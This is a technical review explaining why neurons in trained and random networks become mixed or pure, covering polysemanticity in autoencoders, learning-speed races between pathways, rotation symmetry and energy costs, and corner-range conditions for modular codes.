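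The proof assumes that the signals are uncorrelated. If signals 1 and 2 were correlated, the first step would also contain d₁e₂ᵀ and d₂e₁ᵀ, which connect the groups. The proof also doesn't carry over exactly to ReLU networks, because ReLU activities have a positive average. A neuron in group 2 can therefore supply group 1 with a roughly constant current, and the average gradient for that connection need not be zero. For ReLU networks, the evidence for separate blocks comes from the experiment.

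A similar calculation covers the partly restricted networks. Random encoders and decoders on 1,000 neurons are nearly perpendicular, and if we treat them as exactly perpendicular, each signal builds its own piece of W out of its own encoder and decoder alone. Transposing W and swapping e_c with d_c leaves every d_c · W^q e_c unchanged, so training from zero has to treat the two vectors symmetrically. Only one solution of rank D does this, and its tuning vectors are

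a_c l_c = d_c + e_c / (2s_c)

So a neuron's weight for a total is its decoder weight for that signal plus a fraction of its encoder weight. With s = 1, a neuron in group 1 has these weights:

| Restriction | Weight for total 1 | Weight for total 2 | Result in trained ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | d₁ + e₁/2 | d₂ + e₂/2 | Mixed |
| Encoders and decoders | d₁ + e₁/2 | 0 | Pure |
| Decoders only | d₁ + e₁/2 | e₂/2 | Mixed |
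| Encoders only | d₁ + e₁/2 | d₂ | Mixed |

The linear formula gives the right answer in all four rows and for partial overlap. It also predicts how strong the mixing is. The typical weight for the other signal is a third as large as the weight for the neuron's own signal if only the decoders are restricted, and about four fifths as large if only the encoders are. Fanthomme and Monasson reported that mixing returned in both cases but not how strong it was, so this prediction remains untested.

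### Where the counting argument falls short

Fanthomme and Monasson interpret the support experiments in terms of statistical physics. They suggest that the restrictions change the landscape so that the "entropically favored" matrices, the kind with the most versions, are no longer mixed. They did not measure this number, and in the linear case their explanation is inconsistent with the count. Restricting the supports doesn't alter the four conditions on the 2,000 tuning weights, so there are still 1,996 free numbers for networks in general and 996 for pure ones.

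Mixed solutions are easy to construct in the restricted network. Suppose decoder 2 adds up neurons 3 and 4 with equal weights. Neuron 3 can then carry some of total 1, and neuron 4 can carry the same amount with the opposite sign, without changing output 2. From counting solutions alone, we would therefore expect mixing with separate groups too, but training doesn't produce it.

The outcome depends on which solutions gradient descent can reach. When training starts from W = 0, the columns and rows of W remain combinations of the encoders and decoders. Fanthomme and Monasson showed that, for one signal, the solutions of this kind at a given scale form a one-dimensional family. For two signals, the same count gives a family with 4 free parameters, compared with 3,988 for all rank-2 solutions. Gradient descent never adds a cancelling pair like neurons 3 and 4 because that wouldn't lower the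 loss. Mixing appears in the unrestricted network because the encoders and decoders already give every neuron some weight for both signals. Counting solutions correctly predicts mixing there because a random encoder or decoder resembles a typical member of the full set of solutions. I therefore trust the wiring explanation more than the entropic one.

### Networks that rotation does not leave alone

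The rotation symmetry is exact only for linear neurons. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activities before the ReLU differs from rotating them after it. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) tested how much this matters in an image classifier by transforming the weights of one layer, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the later layers for 50 epochs. Reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive factors lowered accuracy only a little. A random rotation lowered it significantly more, because no change to the next layer's weights can undo it for all inputs.

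Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, worked out what freedom remains in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. The symmetries they consider can only add, duplicate or rescale hidden features, so they cannot freely rotate the hidden activity.

Even so, the tuning directions of ReLU neurons can often rotate, because subtracting the outputs of two neurons with opposite directions cancels the effect of the ReLU, whatever their angle. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) shows this for four neurons whose directions are 90 degrees apart. Rotating all four directions and their output weights by the same angle leaves the output unchanged for every stimulus.

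Theiss and colleagues derive a criterion for when this freedom exists. Each ReLU neuron puts a kink in the output along the boundary where it switches on. Two networks are equivalent, in their sense, if their kinks have the same sum along every boundary and their remaining linear parts agree. The integration task requires outputs that are linear in the totals, so the kinks have to cancel, but they can be anywhere. If the task required max(Y₁, 0) instead, the output would need a kink along Y₁ = 0, and the network would need at least one neuron with that boundary, which is a pure neuron. With 1,000 neurons and fixed random decoders, the kinks cancel only approximately, so the loss is nearly, but not exactly, flat across tuning directions.

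Sigmoidal neurons don't have even this freedom. The difference between two opposite sigmoidal neurons levels off, and if the neurons are mixed, the point where it levels off depends on both totals. Output 1 then picks up an error that varies with total 2 unless other neurons average it out. This could make the loss slightly lower for pure neurons and help to produce the peaks at multiples of 90 degrees in the sigmoidal networks. Counting can't explain the peaks, as Fanthomme and Monasson acknowledge, and nobody has tested this explanation against the alternatives.

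The training algorithm can also break the symmetry. Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. The estimate uses squares, and squaring each entry and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, showed that Adam's behaviour is unchanged only by reorderings and sign flips of the axes, while plain gradient descent's is unchanged by any rotation. In one test, Singh trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The copies stayed equivalent under gradient descent. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention differed by 56%. Maes, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam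 Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space.

A broken symmetry allows a preference for single-neuron axes but does not guarantee one. Adam's first step from W = 0 moves every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. With Gaussian encoders on many neurons, each neuron gets the same tuning direction as under gradient descent, and only the response strengths become more even. Later steps could differ. Fanthomme and Monasson repeated experiments with Adam as a robustness check and still found low-dimensional solutions. Penalties on activity can single out the neuron axes much more directly.

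### Selectivity without any training

If unstructured wiring is enough to produce mixed neurons, they should also appear in untrained networks. When a neuron receives two variables through independent Gaussian weights, its tuning direction is equally likely to be any angle, so the figures in the counting table apply without any argument about solutions. A threshold or a ReLU then gives most of these neurons nonlinear mixed selectivity.

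Reservoir networks, whose random internal connections stay fixed while only the readout learns, fit the prediction. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes an early example, a model of motor sequences in which single neurons responded to both a target's location and its place in the sequence. Recurrence also causes mixing, because each neuron combines the current input with traces of earlier ones.

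*Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (Sederberg and Nemenman, 2019) simulates a task in which rodents judge whether a train of pulses is fast or slow. The networks had excitatory and inhibitory neurons, with a 20% chance of connection between any two. The inputs were scaled so that the average activity did not reveal the answer. Across 14 random networks, about 35% of the neurons (range 14% to 82%) were significantly selective for fast or slow trains. A linear classifier that used the whole population was correct 69% to 86% of the time, close to the 70% to 85% in recordings from mice. When the frequencies changed from 8 and 16 pulses per second to 10 and 20, an average of 22% of the neurons gained or lost their selectivity. These results show that selectivity can arise without training or design, but they don't measure mixing, because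 the experiment varied only one quantity.

Random wiring is a limited source of mixing, especially for combinations of many inputs. Somashekar and Bhalla (2025), in *Discriminating neural ensemble patterns through dendritic computations in randomly connected feedforward networks*, calculated how often axons from several groups of active neurons connect to the same short stretch of a dendrite, a branch that receives a neuron's inputs. If each group has 100 neurons, each with a 20% chance of connecting to the receiving neuron, then a group makes an average of 100 × 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.02 connections to a 10-micrometre stretch of a 10-millimetre dendrite. The probability that four groups all connect to that stretch is about 0.02⁴, or 1.6 in 10 million. A neuron has at least 1,000 such stretches, so at least about 15 neurons in a population of 100,000 receive the full combination. A fifth group would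 make this about 50 times rarer. Somashekar and Bhalla also found that these shared connections make the whole neuron selective only if the dendrite responds in a strongly nonlinear way and there is little background activity.

*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* makes a similar point about randomly connected networks in general. They produce mixed codes, but they use far more neurons than necessary to represent combinations of nearly all the variables at once. In *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) found that models in which cells receive fixed random inputs explained only part of the mixed selectivity recorded in monkey prefrontal neurons. The match improved when they rewired the random network with a rule based on Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons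 that are active together.

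## How chance and learning speed produce mixing during training

The rotation argument can fail when a penalty on activity or a ReLU makes the neuron axes special. Even then, with more neurons than variables, training does not reliably lead each neuron to respond to only one variable. Several features can start out strongest on the same neuron by chance and stay there, and neurons that serve several purposes can learn faster than neurons that serve one.

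### An autoencoder with neurons to spare

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues studied accidental mixing in *Incidental polysemanticity* (2023), which they expanded into a workshop paper, *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. It has n inputs, one per feature, and m hidden neurons, where m ≥ n. In every training example, one feature is 1 and the others are 0.

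Feature i has an encoder W_i, a list of m weights, and the network uses the same list as the decoder for output i. The hidden neurons have no activation function, so when feature i is on, their activities are the entries of W_i, which can be negative. Output j is then ReLU(W_i · W_j). For perfect outputs, every encoder must have length 1, and no two encoders may have a positive dot product.

The loss adds up the squared errors and an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activities:

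L = Σ_i [ (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j)² + λ(|W_i1| + … + |W_im|) ]

Here |W_i| is the length of the encoder and W_ik is its weight on neuron k. For a given length, the penalty is smallest when the encoder lies along a neuron axis. An encoder of length 1 on a single neuron has a penalty of λ, but one spread evenly over four neurons, with a weight of ½ on each, has a penalty of 2λ.

In a pure solution, each feature has a weight of 1 on its own neuron. Features 1 and 2 can also share a neuron, with weights of 1 and −1. When feature 1 is on, the neuron's activity is 1, output 1 is ReLU(1) = 1 and output 2 is ReLU(−1) = 0. When feature 2 is on, the activity is −1 and the two outputs swap. The shared neuron makes no more errors than two pure neurons would, and the penalty is the same, so the loss gives no incentive for or against mixing.

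### How each feature ends up on one neuron

Gradient descent changes each encoder according to three terms, after dropping a common factor of 4:

dW_i/dt = (1 − |W_i|²) W_i − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j) W_j − λ sign(W_i)

The first term, the feature benefit, stretches the encoder towards length 1. The second, interference, pushes apart encoders that point in similar directions. The third, regularisation, moves every non-zero weight towards zero at the same speed.

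If we ignore interference for now, the size of each non-zero weight changes at the rate

d|W_ik|/dt = (1 − |W_i|²)(|W_ik| − θ), with θ = λ/(1 − |W_i|²)

Weights larger than the threshold θ grow and smaller ones shrink. The length of the encoder changes slowly, so the feature benefit and the regularisation must nearly balance. This gives θ ≈ |W_i|²/(|W_i1| + … + |W_im|), an average of the weights' sizes, weighted towards the larger ones. The threshold therefore lies between the smallest and largest weights in size, and rises as small weights disappear.

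In an encoder with only three non-zero weights, all the gaps between weights grow by the same factor, so the weights stay in the same order.

| Stage | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Threshold θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Neuron 3 reaches zero | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.78 |
| End | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Lecomte and colleagues call this dynamic winner-take-all. They show that the sum of the absolute weights falls roughly as 1/(λt), so about 1/(λt)² neurons still carry the feature at time t. With the values from their simulation of this stage (100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001), this formula gives about 10,000 neurons at t = 1,000, 100 at t = 10,000 and one at t = 100,000. The neuron that happened to start with the largest weight wins.

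### Counting the doubly used neurons

Interference is weak early in training if there are many more neurons than features, because random encoders are nearly perpendicular. It becomes important once two encoders have shrunk to a few neurons each but still share one. If their weights on that neuron have the same sign, the dot product is positive and each feature shrinks the other's weight until at least one reaches zero. Lecomte and colleagues call this a malign collision. In a benign collision, the weights have opposite signs, so the dot product is negative and the ReLU cuts it to zero. Nothing then pushes either feature off the neuron, which stays polysemantic.

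The expected number of such neurons follows from three facts:

- There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features.
- The chance that both features of a pair have their largest weight on the same neuron is 1/m.
- The chance that these two weights have opposite signs is ½.

Multiplying them gives n(n − 1)/4m, or about n²/4m. For n = 256:

| Neurons m | Doubly used neurons | Share of neurons | Features that share a neuron |
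|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% | 50% |
| 512 | 32 | 6.3% | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| 2,048 | 8 | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% | 3.1% |

Lecomte and colleagues trained autoencoders with 256 features across this range of widths. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in proportion to n²/m, and the constant of ¼ was fairly accurate.

The formula's success at m = 256 is a little surprising, because it counts pairs and does not include where a feature goes after it loses a malign collision, which happens often when there are as many features as neurons. A different count gives the same answer. Each neuron has room for two features, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight, so 256 neurons have 512 places. If 256 features fill these places at random, with at most one in each, the expected number of neurons with both places full is 256 × (256/512) × (255/511),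 or about 64. These neurons hold half the features. Another 128 neurons hold one feature each, and the remaining 64, a quarter of the total, hold none.

Avoiding doubly used neurons by adding width takes a very wide network. By the formula, the expected number of them is still one at m = 16,384, and a quarter at m = n² = 65,536. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) arrives at the same n² for sparse autoencoders, which are trained to break another network's activity into features. With at least n² neurons, each feature very probably starts with a neuron that is strongly aligned with it and with no other feature. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) applies the collision argument to networks that take several kinds of input, and concludes that for a fixed network size, the fraction of neurons shared between kinds of input grows with the square of the number of kinds.

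### What the accidental mixing depends on

A reader of the original post objected that the result probably depends on two features never being on together. Suppose features 1 and 2 share a neuron with weights of 1 and −1, and both are on. The neuron's activity is then 0, so the network outputs 0 for both features. The reader predicted that polysemantic neurons would become much rarer, and perhaps disappear, if features switched on independently with a fairly high probability.

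Lecomte agreed that the result was sensitive to this assumption but defended it as fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely occur together. How well that defense holds depends on how common the features are. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, a given pair occurs together on one input in 10,000. The examples that penalize sharing are then 100 times rarer than the examples from which the network can learn either feature. If each is active on 30% of inputs, the pair occurs together on 9% of them, and the objection is much stronger. Lecomte agreed that it would be good to measure the effect, but the experiments did not vary how often features occurred together.

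Frequent co-occurrence can also favour mixing. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) shows theoretically that polysemantic units in sparse autoencoders come from features that are often active together. The difference is plausibly that a sparse autoencoder is penalised for every active unit, so using one unit for a frequent pair can incur a smaller penalty than using two.

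The same reader asked why the penalty was needed, since a benign collision does not increase the loss with or without it. Lecomte replied that without the penalty, every hidden neuron would have non-zero weights for every feature, but the hidden layer could be rotated freely, as in the linear networks of the previous section. Mixing in single neurons would then reveal little about the network, and it would be better to study the angles between encoders. With the penalty, all the weights in the trained networks were either 0 or close to 1 or −1, so a neuron could carry at most two features. The penalty therefore removes most of the mixing and leaves only the part due to chance.

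A network's starting parameters can also reduce mixing. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), an earlier experiment with toy networks, a weak L1 penalty left more polysemantic neurons, while a strong one hurt performance on the task. Starting the neurons with negative biases, which keep them inactive unless their input is strong, produced about as many pure neurons as the best penalty, with a lower loss.

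*What Causes Polysemanticity?* also finds incidental polysemanticity when noise in the neurons replaces the L1 penalty, which matters because L1 penalties are uncommon in practice. Lecomte and colleagues analysed the feature benefit and regularisation together but had only an informal argument for what happens when interference is added, so they could not predict how often the neuron with the largest initial weight ends up representing the feature.

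### Matching a ReLU network to a gated linear network

Learning speed can produce mixing without any penalty. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) showed this for ReLU networks in *Make Haste Slowly*. They found simpler networks that learn in the same way and whose learning they could solve exactly.

A ReLU leaves positive currents unchanged and otherwise switches the neuron off, so for any single input, a ReLU network is a linear network of the neurons that are on. A **gated linear network** keeps the linear part and replaces the switching with a fixed list of which groups of neurons are on for which inputs. Each group, together with its incoming and outgoing weights, is a **pathway**. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022), by Andrew Saxe, Shagun Sodhani and Sam Lewallen, introduced these networks.

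Every ReLU network has an exact gated copy, which you can build by giving each neuron its own pathway and recording when the neuron is on. Such a copy is as hard to understand as the original, so Jarvis and colleagues looked for copies with only a few pathways. They accepted one only if its loss followed that of the ReLU network throughout training.

Within a pathway, learning follows a simple equation if the initial weights are small. Let ω be the strength with which the pathway maps one direction of the input to one direction of the output. Then

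τ dω/dt = 2ω(s − dω)

The constant τ sets the time scale, d measures how much the input varies along its direction, and s measures how strongly the input and the target are correlated. Both d and s are averages over the whole dataset, counting examples on which the pathway is off as zero. ω starts tiny, grows like e^(2st/τ) at first, and then levels off at s/d. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the learning time is proportional to 1/s.

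This makes learning a race between pathways. The pathway with the largest s reduces the error first, and the slower ones can learn only from the error that remains. A pathway that is on for more examples and uses more of the inputs and outputs often has a larger s, so sharing can help a pathway win the race even if it doesn't change the final loss.

### A race between two solutions to XOR

The smallest example is a version of exclusive-or (XOR), in which the target is 1 if two inputs have opposite signs and −1 if they have the same sign. No weighted sum of the two inputs can produce this target. Jarvis and colleagues added a third input equal to Δ times the target. If Δ is above zero, a network can determine the target from the third input alone, and the two classes are 2Δ apart along that input.

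They compared two gated networks. One has a pathway for the two positive examples and another for the two negative ones. The first two inputs cancel out within each pair, so only the third input correlates with the target, and s = Δ/2. The other network has four pathways, each active for one example. Nothing cancels, so each pathway uses all three inputs, and s = √(2 + Δ²)/4, a quarter of the length of (1, 1, Δ).

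| Δ | s with two pathways | s with four pathways | Faster network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.35 | Four pathways |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.38 | Four pathways |
| 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.41 | Equal |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | Two pathways |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | Two pathways |

The two values are equal when 4Δ² = 2 + Δ², so the crossover is at Δ = √(2/3) ≈ 0.82, where the gap between the classes is about 1.63. Jarvis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 128 hidden neurons and very small initial weights at several values of Δ. The ReLU network's loss always followed that of the faster gated network.

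For Δ between 0 and 0.82, the ReLU network learned neurons that combine all three inputs, although neurons that respond only to the third input would have solved the task. It learned the combination because that was quicker to learn. Above 0.82, the same kind of network relied on the third input.

### Neurons shared between contexts

A larger task tests whether networks share neurons between contexts. The network receives an item and one of three contexts, each encoded as a one-hot vector, and must output the item's properties. One block of properties holds in every context. Each of three other blocks applies in only one context, and its targets are zero in the other two. The task is nonlinear because the item's effect on the output depends on the context. The network has one hidden layer with more ReLU neurons than it needs, and no penalty favours or discourages sharing.

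Jarvis and colleagues found that four pathways account for the ReLU network's behaviour. A common pathway is on for every example and learns the average response. Each of the other three is on in two of the three contexts, and together they learn what remains. None of the neurons is specific to one context, although giving each context its own group of neurons would be a natural solution.

It is not obvious how pathways that are on in two contexts can produce an output needed in only one. Suppose that for some item, an output should be 3 in context 1 and 0 in contexts 2 and 3. The common pathway learns the average, 1, and the other three make up the difference:

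| Context | Common | On in 1 and 2 | On in 1 and 3 | On in 2 and 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | off | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | off | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | off | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The pathways produce the correct output only in combination. The pathway active in contexts 1 and 2 adds an unwanted 1 in context 2, and the pathway active in contexts 2 and 3 cancels it.

Jarvis and colleagues call these neurons mixed because they serve several contexts. Under the usual definition, a neuron that responded to items in only one context would also be nonlinear mixed, since its activity depends on both the item and the context. Their result is therefore specifically about the reuse of neurons across contexts. The task gives no incentive for this reuse, because a network with a separate group of neurons for each context could fit the targets equally well.

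### Why sharing wins the race

Only some on/off patterns are possible for a ReLU neuron. For example, it can't be on for item 1 in context 1 and item 2 in context 2 but off for the other two combinations. Its net input is the sum of an item weight and a context weight, so its net inputs for the first two combinations add up to the same total as those for the other two. That total would have to be positive for the first pair and zero or negative for the second, which is impossible. Jarvis and colleagues show that in a network with one hidden layer, the useful pathways must switch on either according to the context alone or for just one example.

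Jarvis and colleagues then compared the remaining possibilities by speed. Removing an input or an output from a pathway can never increase its largest s, so pathways that use all of them learn fastest. The common pathway has only positive correlations to learn, so removing examples from it can only slow it down. This leaves two arrangements for the other pathways, with either one or two contexts each. In simulations, the two-context arrangement learned faster and matched the ReLU network's loss.

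As a separate check, Jarvis and colleagues recorded when each hidden neuron was on at various points in training, over several training runs, and sorted the patterns with a standard clustering algorithm. They recovered the same four pathways with four clusters, but with three, one cluster combined two patterns.

With four and five contexts, the ReLU networks again had one common pathway, plus one pathway per context that was off in that context and on in all the others. Each pathway of the second kind is therefore on in two thirds of the contexts when there are three, and in four fifths when there are five.

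Networks with a second hidden layer also shared pathways across contexts. All the neurons in the first layer were on for every example, so it acted as a linear layer shared by all contexts. Neurons in the second layer could now turn on for particular combinations of item and context, but the layer still formed a common pathway and pathways that were on in two contexts. The loss curves differed noticeably across 100 training runs, which they had not done in networks with one hidden layer.

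These tasks are small and very regular. The method helps only if a few pathways are enough to copy the ReLU network, and the exact solutions assume that the weights align early with the main directions of correlation in the data. The starting weights matter too. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) analysed two hidden neurons that learn the same linear output. Each neuron has an imbalance λ, the square of its outgoing weight minus the summed squares of its incoming weights, and gradient descent with small steps keeps λ constant. With suitably scaled inputs, a neuron's learning speed depends on √(4s² + λ²), so a large enough imbalance lets one neuron finish learning before the other has begun. The first neuron then represents the whole output and the second stays nearly silent.

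In the same paper, neurons specialised in a ReLU network but not in a sigmoidal one. An earlier study had found the opposite pattern and attributed it to the activation function. Some of the difference between sigmoidal and ReLU integration networks may likewise come from their starting weights.

### Arbitrary pairs and reusable groups

The two mechanisms produce different kinds of mixed neurons. In the autoencoder, all 32,640 pairs of features are equally likely to share a neuron. A neuron that responds to dogs and aeroplanes is not evidence of a connection between them, and the pairing doesn't help the network. In the context task, the data determine which responses a neuron combines. A neuron that is on in contexts 1 and 2 belongs to a group of neurons with the same pattern, and the group does a specific part of the computation in both contexts.

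This suggests two ways to tell them apart. Retraining the same network from new random weights should produce different accidental pairs but the same groups, even if the groups contain different neurons. Making the network wider should reduce accidental pairs in proportion to 1/m. In the context task, though, extra neurons would probably join the existing pathways, since the theory already assumes more neurons than the task needs.

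The remedies would also differ. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes a way to separate two features that share a neuron by accident. The method duplicates the neuron, halves the outgoing weights of both copies, adds a little noise to their incoming weights and continues training, in the hope that each copy keeps one feature. In the context task, such a split would work against the learning dynamics, because gradient descent finds the shared pathways fastest.

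## When neurons become pure instead

When each signal has its own input and output neurons, a network becomes pure because of its wiring. Neurons can also become pure without special wiring if their activity cannot be negative and both activity and weights are penalized. Both constraints hold in the brain, where a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate and every spike uses energy. Artificial networks have close counterparts in the ReLU, which keeps activity from going negative, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

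### Why a mixed neuron costs more energy

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) that under these constraints, the lowest-energy linear code for independent variables is pure. In a linear code, each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the task variables plus a constant, the neuron's **baseline**, which must be high enough to keep the activity from falling below zero. A code's energy is the average squared activity of each neuron, summed over the neurons.

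Suppose that a and b are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and that two neurons encode them as a cos θ + b sin θ and b cos θ − a sin θ. Without baselines, the energy is 0.67 at every angle, so penalising it would not favour any angle. But these activities are often negative, so each neuron needs a baseline to keep its activity from falling below zero. Because a and b are independent, they sometimes both take the values that push a neuron lowest, so the baseline must be |cos θ| + |sin θ|.

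| Angle θ | Baseline of each neuron | Energy of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (pure) | 1 | 2.67 |
| 15° | 1.22 | 3.67 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 4.67 |

The most thoroughly mixed pair uses 75% more energy than the pure pair and carries the same information. For any number of independent variables with variance σ² and range −r to r, the energy is

(σ² + r²) Σ_j Σ_k M_jk² + r² Σ_j Σ_{k≠l} |M_jk| |M_jl|

where M_jk is the weight of neuron j for variable k. The first part depends only on how strongly the population as a whole encodes the variables. The second part is zero only if every neuron has at most one non-zero weight. The cost on weights matters because a network could otherwise save energy by making its activities tiny and its readout weights huge.

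Whittington and colleagues tested this in networks that had to predict scrambled mixtures of six independent variables. In linear networks with one hidden layer, the hidden neurons became pure when all the constraints applied and were mixed when any one was missing. Penalties that only encouraged sparse activity did not make them pure. In ReLU networks with five hidden layers, every layer became pure when the inputs were linear mixtures of the variables. When those mixtures were cubed, the early layers stayed mixed and only the later ones became pure. The early layers have to undo the cubing, so they cannot be linear in the variables.

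The published theorem was too broad, and Whittington and colleagues have since restricted it to linear codes. Their counterexample has four ReLU neurons with activities max(±(a + b)/√2, 0) and max(±(a − b)/√2, 0). Each neuron is silent for half of the conditions and needs no baseline, so the energy is 0.67, compared with 1.33 for the best linear code with equally large readout weights. All four neurons are mixed, and no non-negative code with the same readout weights uses less energy.

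However, four pure neurons, max(±a, 0) and max(±b, 0), use as much energy, with readout weights of the same size, so the cost doesn't favour either code. The integration networks contain similar ReLU neurons with opposite tuning directions, so a cost on squared activity might not have made them pure. The deep ReLU networks became pure anyway, so either they kept to linear codes or something else favoured the axes. The theorem doesn't determine which. It also can't directly explain why tuning in the sigmoidal integration networks peaked at pure directions, because their loss had no activity cost.

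### Missing corners

The energy argument does not require the variables to be independent. A mixed neuron needs a high baseline because its variables sometimes reach their worst values together, and how often this happens doesn't matter. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to derive an exact condition for when neurons become pure in linear autoencoders that reproduce the variables perfectly. The first version of the paper was titled *Don't Cut Corners*.

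The table uses the light and tone variables, a and b, as an example. It compares a pure pair of neurons with a single mixed neuron that has the same weights for a and b, first when all four conditions are equally common and then when "neither" never occurs. Each entry is the sum of the squared activities, and each code uses the baselines and signs that minimize its energy.

| Condition | All four: pure (a and b) | All four: mixed (a + b) | No "neither": pure (1 − a and 1 − b) | No "neither": mixed (a + b − 1) |
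|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Light only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tone only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

When all four corners of the square are present, splitting the mixed neuron into two pure ones saves energy. Without the "neither" corner, the mixed neuron can lower its baseline by 1, and it then uses less energy than the two pure ones.

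The mixed neuron cannot carry the whole code alone, since it is silent for both "light only" and "tone only", but the network can move part of the code onto it. If the pure neurons keep 90% of their squared weights and the mixed neuron takes the other 10%, the energy falls from 0.667 to 0.633, while the sum of the squared decoder weights rises from 2 to about 2.02. For a smaller shift, the drop in energy shrinks in proportion to the shift, but the rise in squared decoder weights shrinks with its square. Some mixing is therefore worthwhile however heavily the loss penalises weights.

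For the general condition, measure each variable from its mean, and flip its sign if necessary so that its lowest value m_j is no further from the mean than its highest. Let c_jk be the covariance of variables j and k. The optimal code is pure if and only if every possible mixture w of two or more variables satisfies

(lowest value of w · s)² + Σ_{j≠k} w_j w_k c_jk > Σ_j w_j² m_j²

where s is the list of variables. In the example without "neither", the mixture a + b gives −1/9 on the left and 2/9 on the right. The shortfall of 1/3 is the difference between the last two averages in the table.

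The condition also has a geometric form. For two uncorrelated variables, the optimal code is pure if an ellipse centered on the mean, with half-widths |m₁| and |m₂|, fits inside a rubber band stretched around the data points. Correlations tilt the ellipse. If the data fill a square evenly, the ellipse is the circle that touches the square's four sides. If you cut the same triangle off each corner, the circle still fits until the square becomes a regular octagon, so you can remove about 17% of the area before a mixed code becomes better. If the data fill a disc, pure and mixed codes are equally good, so the symmetry under rotation returns.

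Variables can therefore be strongly correlated and still be encoded by pure neurons, provided that every extreme combination occurs at least once. Dorrell and colleagues constructed a dataset in which removing one point changed the optimal code from pure to mixed. Real networks are less sensitive to single points because they do not reproduce their inputs perfectly. In one simulation, the data were the four corners of a square, and one corner had a probability of only 1%. The code was pure when the loss penalised reconstruction errors heavily. With a lighter penalty, the network did better by tolerating an error on the rare corner, and it mixed the variables.

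Dorrell and colleagues show that a full set of corners is enough for purity if the penalty on activity grows faster than the activity itself, as a squared penalty does. If the penalty is proportional to activity, mixed codes can be as good as pure ones.

### Corner cutting in trained networks

Dorrell and colleagues then tested whether corners also matter in nonlinear networks, which the proof doesn't cover. In one task, a network with a ReLU hidden layer saw an image with a single bright pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in ("where") and which of nine places it occupied within that region ("what"). When the two were independent, the hidden neurons separated them only if training penalized activity and weights. Removing extreme combinations of the two (the corners) from the training data made the neurons increasingly mixed, but removing the whole diagonal did not.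 Correlations that left the corners in place caused less mixing than removing corners did, even when both created the same amount of statistical dependence.

Recurrent networks allow a cleaner test because the timing of two signals determines which combinations of their values occur. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks, with non-negative activity and the usual penalties, to produce two sine waves of different frequencies. If one frequency is twice the other, the outputs are x = cos ωt and y = cos 2ωt = 2x² − 1. Whenever x is 1 or −1, y is 1, so the corners (1, −1) and (−1, −1) never occur, and the neurons became mixed. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the two waves eventually come arbitrarily close to every combination, and the neurons became pure. Ratios such as 2:3 leave gaps, but the corners are full enough that pure neurons are still the better solution.

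ReLU networks showed the same pattern in a harder task, where they received pulses at two frequencies and had to output one wave at the difference of the frequencies and another at the sum. ReLU networks also learned to copy the activity of randomly connected "teacher" networks. The learning networks' neurons stayed pure (Dorrell and colleagues say "modular") when the teacher's neurons were correlated but all combinations of their extreme values still occurred, and became mixed when those combinations disappeared.

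The condition may also resolve a puzzle about grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. In one experiment, rewards distorted the grid, so the cells carried information about both place and reward. In another, the grid rotated and the cells remained purely spatial. Whittington and colleagues had attributed the difference to whether place and reward were independent. Dorrell and colleagues point out that they were not independent in either experiment, but that in the one with undistorted grids, the animals sometimes foraged for randomly placed rewards, so every combination of place and reward was possible. When Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to track position and distance to a reward, the two variables stayed in separate neurons unless the reward had fixed locations in every room.

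### Low-dimensional activity and cell types

The energy theories predict neurons aligned with particular variables. Langdon and Engel's theorem about low-dimensional activity addresses the broader question of when neurons fall into distinct types at all. They proved that the number of types approaches n as the variance outside the first n dimensions of the activity goes to zero. They checked this by controlling the dimensionality of networks during training, and also found support in recordings from across the mouse brain.

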